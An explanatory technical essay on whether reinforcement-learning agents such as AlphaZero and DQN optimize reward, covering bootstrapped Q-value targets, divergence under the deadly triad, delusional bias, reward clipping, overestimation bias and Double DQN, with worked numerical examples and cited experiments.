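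Turner denies that AlphaZero optimizes reward, because its learned ratings may track something else. But he accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on reward itself. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which chooses actions by considering possible futures and the rewards in them. In a footnote to his 2022 essay, he suggested that the key factor is probably the fraction of computation that comes from search at runtime. He has also pointed out that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its tree search, which suggests to him that most of its skill is in the network.

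One critic, Branwen, who posts as gwern, answered that tree search is optimal in the limit. He argues that if the program expands the tree for long enough, every branch ends in a finished game with its true reward, so errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. He describes the network as a cache, a store of answers that saves the program from computing them again. Since caching doesn't change which function is computed, in his view adding a network doesn't change what the search is for.

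He also notes that Go and chess programs with tree search became known for giving up pieces or territory when ahead, to make victory more certain, and for taking big risks when behind. Their reward depended only on winning or losing, not on the margin.

This is good evidence that the programs were not pursuing captured pieces or territory, but weaker evidence about whether the search was responsible. A value network trained on wins and losses could learn that a safe small lead is better than a risky large one, and a program that used the network without search would then play in the same style.

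The comparison with a cache is partly right. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, Jang explains how to build AlphaGo from scratch and describes how the search suggests a better move at every turn, which gives the network a training target. The network therefore stores the results of earlier searches, but unlike an ordinary cache, it returns only an approximation of what the search would have returned. The stored results can contain an older network's mistakes, because the earlier searches used that network to value the positions where they stopped.

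How much the network matters depends on the amount of search. *Accelerating MCTS with Optimized Policies* (2026) sets out an earlier result about programs of this kind. As the number of simulations $N$ grows, the share of its simulations that the program gives to each move approaches the distribution $\bar\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \bar\pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{N(s)}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(s,\cdot)\,\|\,\bar\pi(s,\cdot)\big)$$

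Here $Q$ is the search's current estimate of each move's value, $\pi_0$ is the network's initial estimate of which moves are good, and $C$ is a constant that controls exploration. The program thus maximizes estimated value minus a penalty, measured by the KL term, for departing from $\pi_0$. The penalty shrinks as the search continues.

Suppose a chess program is choosing between a capture and a quiet move. The network gives the capture a probability of 0.9, but the search values it at 0.5 and the quiet move at 0.6. With $C$ = 1 and 100 simulations, the formula gives the capture a 68% share, so a program that plays the move with the largest share captures even though its search values the quiet move more highly. With 10,000 simulations, the quiet move gets 91%. These results fit both gwern's claim that search eventually overrides a mistaken preference for captures and Turner's claim that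 the answer depends on how much the search contributes.

Another of gwern's own comments shows how search can fail to correct the network. He suggested that attacks that beat strong Go programs work by pushing the collapse of the program's position too many moves ahead for the network to detect. The network may then give the relevant moves such low values that the tree search never finds the collapse. The search is still optimal in the limit, since it would find the collapse if it ran for long enough, but in an actual game the program loses.

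*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) studies the gap between strong and perfect play in AlphaZero-style programs. It uses Connect Four and Chomp, which are simple enough that researchers can check a program's moves against perfect play. Even superhuman results don't show that a program has searched far enough to correct its network's errors.

Gwern's argument also requires the reward in the agent's model to match the real reward, because a search converges on the reward in its model. AlphaZero meets this condition because the rules of chess determine who has won. But an agent that searched with an outdated model of the three-cell world would walk to the worthless coin and ignore the new button, no matter how many moves it looked ahead.

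### What the dispute implies for a DQN

By Turner's criterion, a DQN is clearly not a reward optimizer, because it doesn't use any of its runtime computation to search for reward. The argument from convergence doesn't make it one either, because a DQN has nothing that could converge while it is choosing. If it spent an hour on a single screen, it would compute the same Q-values as in the first few milliseconds. In gwern's comparison, a DQN is a cache without the function, so it can't correct a wrong entry while choosing.

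Elsewhere, gwern himself accepts that model-free methods don't necessarily build any planning for reward into the policy, although he considers this a minor point that distracts from the important cases. He expects model-based agents to outperform model-free ones because an agent that can plan doesn't have to wait for a reward before changing its behaviour. Q-learning is model-free, so his concession also applies to a DQN.

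His other argument for AlphaZero was that the network's value estimates come from the reward signal. This is also true of a DQN's Q-values, but it is equally true of REINFORCE's preferences, which come entirely from past returns. If coming from reward were enough to make an agent a reward maximizer, greedy selection over Q-values would add nothing to the argument.

A better defence is to treat training as the search. Each Q-learning update looks one move ahead, along a transition the agent has experienced. The proof that tabular Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ then corresponds to tree search's optimality in the limit. On this view, the agent and learning algorithm together are a slow reward maximizer, and the frozen network stores the results of the search so far.

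This defence works for a small table, such as the one in the button test, but it is much weaker for a DQN, because a network playing Atari doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. Even gwern expects that most deep reinforcement-learning agents won't converge fully outside simple problems such as the board game Othello. The correction also stops when training stops, and the agent then acts on whatever its Q-values have come to estimate. That may not be the return, because the target for most Q-values consists largely of another Q-value.

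## Bootstrapped targets and what a learned Q-value refers to

### How reward enters the table

In the three-cell world, only the last move on the way to the coin brings a reward, so the TD target for moving right from cell 3 is just the observed reward of 1. The targets for moving right from cells 1 and 2 consist entirely of the agent's discounted estimates, even after a thousand episodes.

Suppose the agent starts with zeros, walks straight to the coin in every episode and uses a step size of 0.5, so that each update moves an entry halfway to its target. The entries for moving right then develop as follows:

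| Episode | Cell 1, target | Cell 1, new entry | Cell 2, target | Cell 2, new entry | Cell 3, new entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.101 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.405 | 0.253 | 0.788 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.557 | 0.405 | 0.844 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.766 | 0.898 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

The coin first affects the entry for cell 1 in episode 3, as it does with a step size of 1. After five episodes that entry has reached 0.405, half its correct value. An agent that averaged the returns it observed would have had the correct 0.81 after one episode.

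An entry can also be updated without gaining any information about reward. If the agent tries moving left from cell 1 at the start of the second episode, the target is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the entry stays at 0. If the table had started with arbitrary numbers instead of zeros, the update would have mixed one arbitrary number with another.

More frequent rewards reduce the share of each target that comes from the estimate, but often not by much. If an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever and the discount is 0.99, a common setting for Atari, the correct Q-value is 100. The target is then 1 from the observed reward plus 99 from the estimate.

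### Why tables converge and networks may not

When Q-values are stored in a table, this circularity does no lasting harm. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and no entry is off by more than 1. Only the estimated part of each target contains error, and the discount shrinks it, so each expected target is off by at most 0.9. If the agent replaced every entry with its expected target, the largest error would fall by at least 10%, and after 22 such rounds, less than 10% of the original error would remain.

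A real agent sees one transition at a time, and the transitions may be noisy. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that tabular Q-learning still converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the agent never stops updating any entry and shrinks its step sizes suitably. The usual version of the result also assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount below 1, and that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

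"Suitably" means that the step sizes for each entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The steps then shrink slowly enough for the updates to undo any initial error and fast enough for the noise to average out.

A DQN has no separate entries. All its Q-values come from the same weights, so an update to one of them shifts others, possibly including the one in its own target. Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, derive a condition under which this goes wrong. Without a target network, the gap between a Q-value and its target grows exponentially if, at every update,

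$$\gamma\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a) \cdot \nabla_\theta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') > \|\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\|^2$$

and nothing else holds the next state's value in place. In words, the update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate. In a table this can't happen, because changing one entry leaves the others alone. In a video game, consecutive screens look much alike, so a network tends to treat them alike, and the two gradients are often close.

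### A two-state example of divergence

In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a small example that shows the problem without any noise. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) use it to introduce their experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. One state leads to another, and there is no reward, so the correct value of both is 0. The learner has a single weight $w$. It estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$, so both estimates would be exactly right with $w = 0$.

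The target for the first state is $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w$. If the learner updates only this state, then:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = w\,[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)]$$

For any discount above 0.5, the factor in brackets is greater than 1, so $w$ grows without limit unless it starts at 0. A smaller step size only slows the growth. With a discount of 0.9, a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, the estimate for the first state is 1 and its target is 1.8. The update raises the estimate to 1.08 but also raises the target to 1.944, so the error grows from 0.8 to 0.864. After 100 updates, the predicted return is about 2,200, even though the environment contains no reward.

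Updating the second state often enough would keep $w$ from diverging. If that state leads back to itself, its target is $1.8w$, which is below its estimate of $2w$, so each update there multiplies $w$ by 0.96. One such update for every update of the first state is too few, since 1.08 × 0.96 is above 1, but two are enough.

An agent that learned only from its current behaviour would get this balance right automatically, because it would spend most of its time in the second state. But Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns about greedy play from data another policy produced, such as exploratory moves and old transitions in the replay buffer. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation (a network or other formula in place of a table) the "deadly triad".

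The triad makes divergence possible but not inevitable. When van Hasselt and colleagues gave the two-state learner a second adjustable weight, its estimates rose sharply and then returned to 0.

### What a target network does

A target network holds the target fixed between periodic copies of the weights. If the two-state learner copies $w$ into its target only once every 100 updates, $w$ approaches 1.8 times the old copy before the next copy raises the target and the process repeats. A hundred updates now multiply $w$ by 1.8 instead of 2,200, but $w$ still grows without bound. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that target networks slow the divergence in this example but do not prevent it.

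Some modified versions have proven guarantees. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, add two projections to the target network's updates and a penalty on large weights. They show that Q-learning with a linear approximator then converges, though the penalty changes the solution it reaches. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) describes another guarantee for the linear case, one that relies on truncation as well as a target network. Neither guarantee covers a DQN, because its network is not linear.

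A target network also has a drawback, because its estimates are out of date. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a trade-off between stability and recency, and proposes prioritizing updates where the old and current networks agree. A target network is not the only remedy. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) asked when a network's updates, at least to a first approximation, shrink the largest error, as updates to a table do. They used the answer to build an algorithm that learned simulated robot control stably without a target network.

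### How often DQN diverges in practice

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true Q-value could fall outside −100 to 100. They counted a run as a "soft divergence" if it produced a Q-value outside that range.

No run diverged without limit, but 61% of the runs that bootstrapped from the current network in the simplest way crossed the bound at some point. Estimates frequently passed a million and then typically fell back below 100. The variants with a target network were the most stable. One of these was double Q-learning, which also corrects for overestimation bias and crossed the bound in about 10% of runs.

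Soft divergence was much less common with less bootstrapping. The simplest variant crossed the bound in 94% of runs when it used one observed reward and then an estimate, but in only 21% when it added up ten observed rewards first. Larger networks were less stable in this variant, with soft divergence in 67% of runs against 53% for small ones, although the researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables.

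Runs with impossible Q-values generally played worse. Some with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well because the ranking of the actions stayed roughly intact. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the 200 million common in Atari research, so the results mostly concern early training.

Wang and Ueda did see DQN diverge outright on the game Space Invaders. In one experiment, they randomly discarded half of the transitions that the agent collected, and trained on the squared error instead of a common substitute that limits the effect of large errors. In another, once the replay buffer was full, they overwrote stored transitions at random rather than oldest first. In both experiments, the agent often had to bootstrap from a state whose next transition was missing from the data, so no training example corrected the estimate for that state.

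C-DQN is a convergent version of DQN. For every transition, it computes the usual DQN error, which uses the target network's value for the next state, and a second error that uses the current network's value instead. It then trains on the larger of the two. On a fixed set of data, the loss cannot rise when the target network changes, provided that each round of training reduces it. This does not guarantee that the Q-values reach $Q^*$. C-DQN learned stably with half the data missing and did about as well as DQN under normal conditions.

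### What a stable Q-value estimates

Most reported DQNs have finite, plausible Q-values, so divergence is a limited objection to reading those values as predictions of return. It is harder to say which return they predict.

Designers intend learned Q-values to estimate $Q^*$, the return under optimal play. One could also read a Q-value as a forecast of what the agent will receive if it takes the action and then continues greedily. The two readings agree if the Bellman optimality equation holds exactly for every state-action pair, but otherwise they can differ a great deal. The agent in the earlier example never leaves cell 1 because its entries there are 0.779 for left and 0.76 for right. The entry for left is off by only 0.05 as an estimate of $Q^*$, but by 0.779 as a forecast of the agent's own return, which is 0.

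Training adjusts each Q-value to agree with the observed reward and the next Q-value. It does this only on the transitions in the data, and only as far as the network can represent the result. If training settles, the Q-values may be consistent with one another within these limits and still differ from both $Q^*$ and any return the agent will get, because training does not fit them directly to either.

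### Delusional bias

*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) identifies one source of error in bootstrapped targets, called delusional bias. A TD target is computed as if the agent will take the best action in the next state. But a network of limited size can't express every policy, and the weights that make the agent choose one action in the current state may prevent it from choosing the assumed action in the next. Unlike overestimation bias, delusional bias doesn't depend on noise.

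Their example has four states in a row and two actions, which one can call "stop" and "continue". Continuing leads to the next state, and continuing from state 4 pays 2 and ends the episode. Stopping ends the episode with nothing, except in state 1, where it pays 0.3 and has a one-in-ten chance of moving the agent to state 4. There is no discount. The approximator has two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and computes its Q-values like this:

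| State | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\theta_2$ | $0.8\,\theta_1$ |
| 2 | 0 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ |
| 3 | 0 | $-\theta_1$ |
| 4 | $\theta_2$ | $-\theta_1$ |

The best plan is to continue all the way, which gives a return of 2. A greedy agent with these Q-values can't follow it, because continuing in state 2 requires a positive $\theta_1$ and continuing in state 3 requires a negative one. The best policy it can follow is to stop in state 1 and, if it lands in state 4, continue there. The expected return of this policy is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

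Suppose the learner fits its weights to one state at a time, from state 4 back to state 1, an order that Lu and colleagues single out as especially harmful. For state 4, it sets $\theta_1$ to −2, which correctly gives continuing a value of 2. The target for continuing from state 3 is also 2, so the weights don't change. The target for state 2 is again 2, but matching it requires changing $\theta_1$ to 2.5. With that weight, continuing from state 1 also has a value of 2, which matches its target.

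The Q-value for continuing from state 1 is now 2, the return of the best plan. But an agent that acts on the final weights continues twice and then stops in state 3, where continuing has a value of −2.5, so it receives nothing. The best plan is possible, but no setting of the two weights would make the agent carry it out.

Ordinary Q-learning does less badly here but still learns the wrong policy. When the agent explores half the time, the weights settle near −0.235 and 0.279. The agent then stops in both states 1 and 4, for a return of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Its Q-value for continuing from state 4 is 0.235, although that move always gives a reward of 2. The approximator can express the policy with a return of 0.5, and Q-learning finds that policy without the conflicting updates, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain the failure.

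Delusional bias can also make a wrong discount work better than the right one. Lu and colleagues construct a case in which an agent trained without discounting earns less undiscounted reward than an agent trained with a discount of 0, which ignores future rewards. Their method stores each value with the choices it assumes and drops the value if those choices are incompatible.

They argue that the problem affects every approximator of fixed size, including deep networks, because there will always be some combination of choices it can't represent. That is true, but a large network may be able to represent all the combinations that matter in a given game. The two-weight example shows that the bias exists, but not how much it harms a DQN.

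### Low Bellman error, high value error

One might hope to find out whether Q-values are accurate by checking how well they satisfy the Bellman equation. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this check is unreliable. They study the simpler task of predicting the return of a fixed policy. The Bellman error $\epsilon$ is the difference between a Q-value and its expected target, and the value error $\Delta$ is the difference between the Q-value and the true return. The two obey:

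$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$$

Errors in the same direction therefore largely cancel. With a discount of 0.99, if every Q-value is too high by 100, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. If every Q-value is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is also 1, even though the errors in the Q-values are a hundred times smaller.

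Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose a learner in the three-cell world has only a fixed record of episodes in which the agent always moved right. If its entries for moving right from cells 1, 2 and 3 are 4.05, 4.5 and 1, and its entry for moving left from cell 3 is 5, the Bellman optimality equation holds exactly on every recorded transition. A greedy agent with this table walks to cell 3, then moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 without ever taking the coin, because 5 is more than 1. Any number above 1 could replace the 5 with the same result, as long as the entries for moving right from cells 1 and 2 are adjusted to match. An agent that could still explore would soon try moving left from cell 3 and correct the entry, but a learner limited to the fixed record can't.

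Fujimoto and colleagues compared two training methods on five simulated robot tasks. One minimizes the Bellman error directly and can change both the Q-value and its target to do so. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, moves each Q-value towards a target that it holds fixed, much as a DQN does. On the humanoid task, with data from a slightly noisy version of the policy, the direct method reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53, compared with 138 for fitted Q-evaluation. But its predictions of return were off by 69% of the average true value, compared with 3% for fitted Q-evaluation.

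Wang and Ueda found the same pattern in agents that choose their own actions. On Pong and Space Invaders, an agent trained to minimize the Bellman error directly reached a much smaller loss than DQN but learned almost nothing. These results favour DQN's way of learning. They also mean that a small training loss is poor evidence that a network predicts return. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to compare its Q-values with the returns the agent actually obtains.

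### Learning from complete returns

Replacing bootstrapped targets with complete observed returns does not make convergence easy to prove. Monte Carlo Exploring Starts uses complete returns and stores its estimates in an ordinary table. Each episode begins with some state-action pair, every pair has a chance of being the starting point, and the agent then acts greedily until the end. Each table entry is the average of the returns observed for that pair. Sutton wrote in 1999 that it was hard to imagine a reinforcement-learning method simpler or more likely to converge, but nobody had proved that it always does.

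Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, give examples in which it settles on the wrong values. The smaller example has three states. Moving earns a reward of 1 and staying put earns 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and every action has a one-in-ten chance of ending the episode. An agent that always moves has an expected return of 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Yet from one set of starting values, 99.6% of runs converged to about 1.615 for both actions in every state.

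A return depends on everything the agent did after the action. If its greedy policy at the time stayed put in some later state, the return was low, and that low return remains in the average after the policy has changed. The experimenters choose the starting points based on the agent's current estimates so that it cycles through six policies, each of which stays put in some state.

The agent often reaches the best policy but doesn't keep it. It has tried staying less often than moving, so each new return changes the average for staying more than the average for moving. Under the best policy, even staying is followed by high returns, so the average for staying catches up with the average for moving and the agent switches back.

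This version updates only the pair that begins each episode. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that it converges to $Q^*$ if the learner takes larger steps for actions it samples less often in a given state. For the more common version, which updates every pair on its first occurrence in an episode, their evidence comes from 40,000 simulated runs of a 13-state example, each a billion steps long. By their fitted formula, the share of runs that escaped the wrong values fell from about 19% to 0.01% as they based the initial averages on more observations.

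Both examples need a contrived rule for choosing starting points, and earlier work had proved that the first version converges when all pairs are equally likely to start an episode. But they show that greedy learning can fail even when there is no bootstrapping, network noise or missing data. The values near 1.615 are averages over the returns of several policies and don't match the return of any of them. Tabular Q-learning, which does bootstrap, avoids this error. Its targets use the current estimate of the best next action, so an earlier policy's poor play doesn't lower an action's value for long.

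### Exact predictions of a processed reward

If a DQN had none of these problems and learned its targets perfectly, its Q-values would predict the reward as the training program processes it. In the Atari experiments, the program clips and discounts the reward.

In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping makes a pellet worth 25 points and a ghost worth up to 1,600 both count as 1, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), some games, such as Bowling or Skiing, are impossible to solve when the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones. The same paper says that clipping still works well overall, because in many Atari games it is a good strategy to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size.

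Removing the clipping alone doesn't work, because the size of the updates then varies between games by a factor of more than a million, and no single step size suits them all. Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales the targets to a standard range during learning. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, measured in game points, stay the same. The Q-values then refer to the game's actual rewards, though still discounted.

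Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games, with a median improvement of only 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%, but the agents played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership. The Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned it many points and took it to the next level, but it finished with a lower total than the clipped agent.

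The researchers attribute the result in Time Pilot partly to the discount. At a discount of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and at 15 decisions a second, 69 steps take less than five seconds. Even an agent with perfect Q-values for the unclipped rewards would mostly ignore rewards a minute away. Wang and Ueda, who did not clip rewards, used discounts of up to 0.9998, at which a reward almost four minutes away still counts for half. Their agent got the best test result then known on Skiing, one of the games that *Return-based Scaling* lists as unsolvable with clipped rewards.

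## Overestimation: choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates

A greedy agent tends to choose actions whose Q-values are too high and pass over those whose Q-values are too low. Something similar happens during training, because the TD target uses the highest estimate for the next state. The resulting upward error is called overestimation bias.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

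Suppose an agent has an estimate $X_i$ for each of $m$ actions, and each estimate is right on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ equals the true value $\mu_i$. On average, the highest estimate is then at least as high as the value of the best action. The proof takes two lines:

$$\max_j X_j \ \ge\ X_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_j X_j] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[X_i] = \mu_i \quad \text{for every } i, \text{ and so} \quad \mathbb{E}[\max_j X_j] \ \ge\ \max_i \mu_i$$

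The two sides are equal only if the estimate for the best action never falls below any of the others. If noise sometimes gives another action a higher estimate, the highest estimate is too high on average, even though no individual action's estimate is.

In 1993, Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz calculated the size of the bias for a simple case. All $m$ actions have the same true value, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. On average, $m$ such errors cut this interval into $m+1$ equal pieces, so the largest error lies one piece below the top. The interval has length $2\varepsilon$, which gives a bias of

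$$\varepsilon - \frac{2\varepsilon}{m+1} = \varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The bias is a third of $\varepsilon$ with two actions, $0.6\,\varepsilon$ with four, and almost $0.9\,\varepsilon$ with 18, the most that an Atari game offers. It is largest when the actions' true values are equal. If one action is better than the rest by more than $2\varepsilon$, its estimate is always the highest and the bias disappears.

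Overestimation doesn't require the errors to be independent, or even random. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if $m$ actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but have a mean square of $C$, then the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With four actions and a mean square of 0.01, this minimum is about 0.058. It occurs when three estimates are too high by 0.058 and the fourth is too low by 0.173.

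A more flexible network doesn't necessarily reduce overestimation. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions the same true values, which varied smoothly across states and peaked at 2. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at 11 of the 13 integer states from −6 to 6, leaving out a different pair each time. The highest of the ten estimates was too high by 0.47 on average with degree-6 polynomials, which couldn't match all the points, and by 3.35 with degree-9 polynomials, which could. The error grew because the more flexible curves were further from the true values where they had no data.

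### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

Consider a world without any reward, where every correct Q-value is 0. Each state has four actions, the errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the discount is 0.9. If the estimates start out right on average, the highest of four is 0.06 too high, so the average target is 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. Training therefore raises the Q-values to about 0.054. In the next round, the highest estimate averages 0.114 and the target 0.103. The rise stops at the bias $b$ that reproduces itself:

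$$b = 0.9\,(b + 0.06), \qquad b = 0.54$$

The agent now predicts a return of 0.54, even though it has never received a reward and no new error is larger than 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same errors produce a bias of 5.94.

When Q-values are stored in a table and the step sizes shrink suitably, the noise in the entries and the bias it causes both go to zero, but this is not guaranteed for a DQN.

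A bias that is equal across actions does not change which action the agent chooses, because it adds the same constant to every Q-value. But the bias depends on the number of actions and the size of the errors, which can differ from one part of the environment to another.

For example, suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 0.05, and another leads to a room with four actions, each of which ends the episode with no reward. If the agent has learned the 0.05 exactly but its estimates in the room have errors of up to 0.1, the target for entering the room averages 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. The agent learns to enter the room and gets no reward. With only two actions in the room, the target would average 0.03, and the agent would take the 0.05 instead. The target is higher with four actions because each additional estimate is another chance for a large upward error. Whether such an error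 changes the agent's choice depends on how far apart the true values are.

### Double Q-learning and Double DQN

The maximum in the TD target uses the same numbers to select an action and to estimate its value. The error that made the action look best is therefore also part of the estimate. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, separates the two steps. The agent keeps two tables, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and assigns each experience at random to one of them. To update $Q_A$, it uses the target

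$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

and to update $Q_B$, it swaps the roles of the tables.

Suppose four actions are all worth 0, and $Q_A$ has the entries 0.08, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.05. Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest entry, 0.08. Double Q-learning looks up the first action in $Q_B$ instead, where it might find −0.02. The errors in $Q_B$ come from different experiences, so the value it finds there averages 0.

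When the actions differ in value, this method underestimates the value of the best action instead. If $Q_A$ selects an action worth 1 nine times in ten and an action worth 0 otherwise, $Q_B$'s estimate averages 0.9, although the best action is worth 1. An agent choosing by $Q_A$ would also receive 0.9 on average.

Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no additional network. The current network selects the next action and the target network evaluates it:

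$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

The separation is incomplete because the target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. Right after each copying step, the two networks are identical, so the target value is the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

### The Atari experiments

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether the bias occurs in practice and does harm, using 49 Atari games. They trained Double DQN for 200 million frames per game with the same network and settings as DQN, so only the target differed. These settings had been tuned for DQN, which put Double DQN at a disadvantage. The games are deterministic, so randomness in the environment couldn't cause the errors.

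During training, the researchers regularly averaged the network's highest Q-value at each step over 125,000 steps of play. After training, they ran each agent's best learned policy and averaged the actual discounted return from each state it visited. Without bias, the predictions at the end of training would have matched these returns.

DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games, though by varying amounts. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they rose so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to its returns, and its training on these two games was far more stable. Double DQN also has all three parts of the deadly triad (it bootstraps, learns off-policy and uses a network), so the comparison points to overestimation, rather than the triad, as the cause of DQN's instability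 in these games.

To compare scores across games, the researchers set random play at 0% and a human player at 100%. They started some test episodes with up to 30 idle steps and others from positions that a human expert had reached.

| Start of episode | Measure over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle steps | Median | 93% | 115% | not reported |
| Idle steps | Mean | 241% | 330% | not reported |
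| Human positions | Median | 47% | 88% | 117% |
| Human positions | Mean | 122% | 273% | 475% |

With idle starts, the score rose from 233% to 617% on Road Runner and from 17% to 397% on Double Dunk. But overestimation didn't always hurt performance, since DQN played optimally on Pong even though its predictions were slightly too high.

Because the untuned agents differed only in their targets, their results are good evidence that overestimation was lowering DQN's scores. The tuned agent's results are harder to interpret. The researchers updated its target network a third as often, which keeps the two networks different for longer, but they also reduced exploration and changed the network's last layer.

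### Later remedies

Xue, Kudenko and Khosla write in *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning* (2026) that later methods have reduced the bias without removing it. They argue that Double DQN can still overestimate because its two networks aren't independent. Clipped double Q-learning trains two separate networks and uses the lower estimate, which prevents overestimation but tends to produce values that are too low. Averaged DQN averages the estimates from several earlier versions of the network, but the best number of versions varies from task to task.

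Xue and colleagues compare several tabular methods in a small environment where the bias is easy to see. In state A, moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to state B, which has 20 actions. Each ends the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the agent should always move right.

The noise makes this hard to learn. If an agent tried each action in B ten times and averaged the rewards, the highest of its 20 averages would typically be about 0.49, even though every action is worth −0.1. It would have to try each action about 350 times before the highest average typically fell below zero.

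Xue and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times. At first, Q-learning and SARSA both moved left much more often than right. SARSA's target uses the next action the agent actually takes instead of the maximum, but the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so the bias remains. Double Q-learning recovered quickly. When the researchers made every reward in B exactly −0.1 but added small random errors to the tables after each episode, Q-learning still overestimated. Without random rewards or table errors, the overestimation disappeared.

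QV-learning, an older method that Xue and colleagues combined with a replay buffer, performed best. It learns a value $V(s)$ for each state as well as the Q-values, and trains both towards the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. The target contains no maximum, so a single bad reward in B is enough to make $V(B)$ negative. QV-learning avoided the bias from the start, even when B had 100 actions.

This environment suits QV-learning because all the actions in B are equally bad. With replay, $V(s)$ reflects a mixture of the agent's past policies. If one action in B were excellent and the rest poor, $V(B)$ would stay too low until the agent had chosen the excellent action often enough. Xue and colleagues prove that QV-learning converges to $Q^*$, but the proof assumes that $V(s)$ and the Q-value of the chosen action eventually agree. They support this assumption with experiments. They report that a deep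 version, DVQN, matched or outperformed seven other methods on ten Atari games.

### Maximizing the prediction instead of the return

Double Q-learning corrects the training target, but a trained Double DQN still takes the action with the highest Q-value from a single network. Even if each Q-value were right on average, the Q-value of the chosen action would tend to be too high. It is always at least as high as the Q-value of the best action, which on average equals that action's true value, and the chosen action can't be worth more than the best one. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

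An agent that gets less reward than it predicted hasn't necessarily chosen badly. If all its estimates are equally unreliable and it knows nothing else, taking the highest is usually the best it can do. But when some estimates are less reliable than others, taking the highest can be a mistake.

Suppose an agent has ten actions and knows that one is worth exactly 0.5. The other nine are worth 0.3 each, but its estimates of them have independent errors spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. Each of the nine has a one-in-six chance of being estimated above 0.5, so there is an 81% chance that at least one is. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it predicts a return of 0.55 on average and receives 0.34. If it ignored the nine uncertain estimates, it would receive 0.5 every time.

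Adding more poor actions makes the result worse. With 99 of them instead of nine, the agent predicts about 0.59 and almost always receives 0.3. The prediction rises as the return falls, even though the agent follows the same rule without error. This challenges the argument that picking the highest estimate amounts to maximizing return more seriously than estimation error alone does. Errors unrelated to the choice would tend to cancel out over many decisions, but greedy selection favours overestimated actions.

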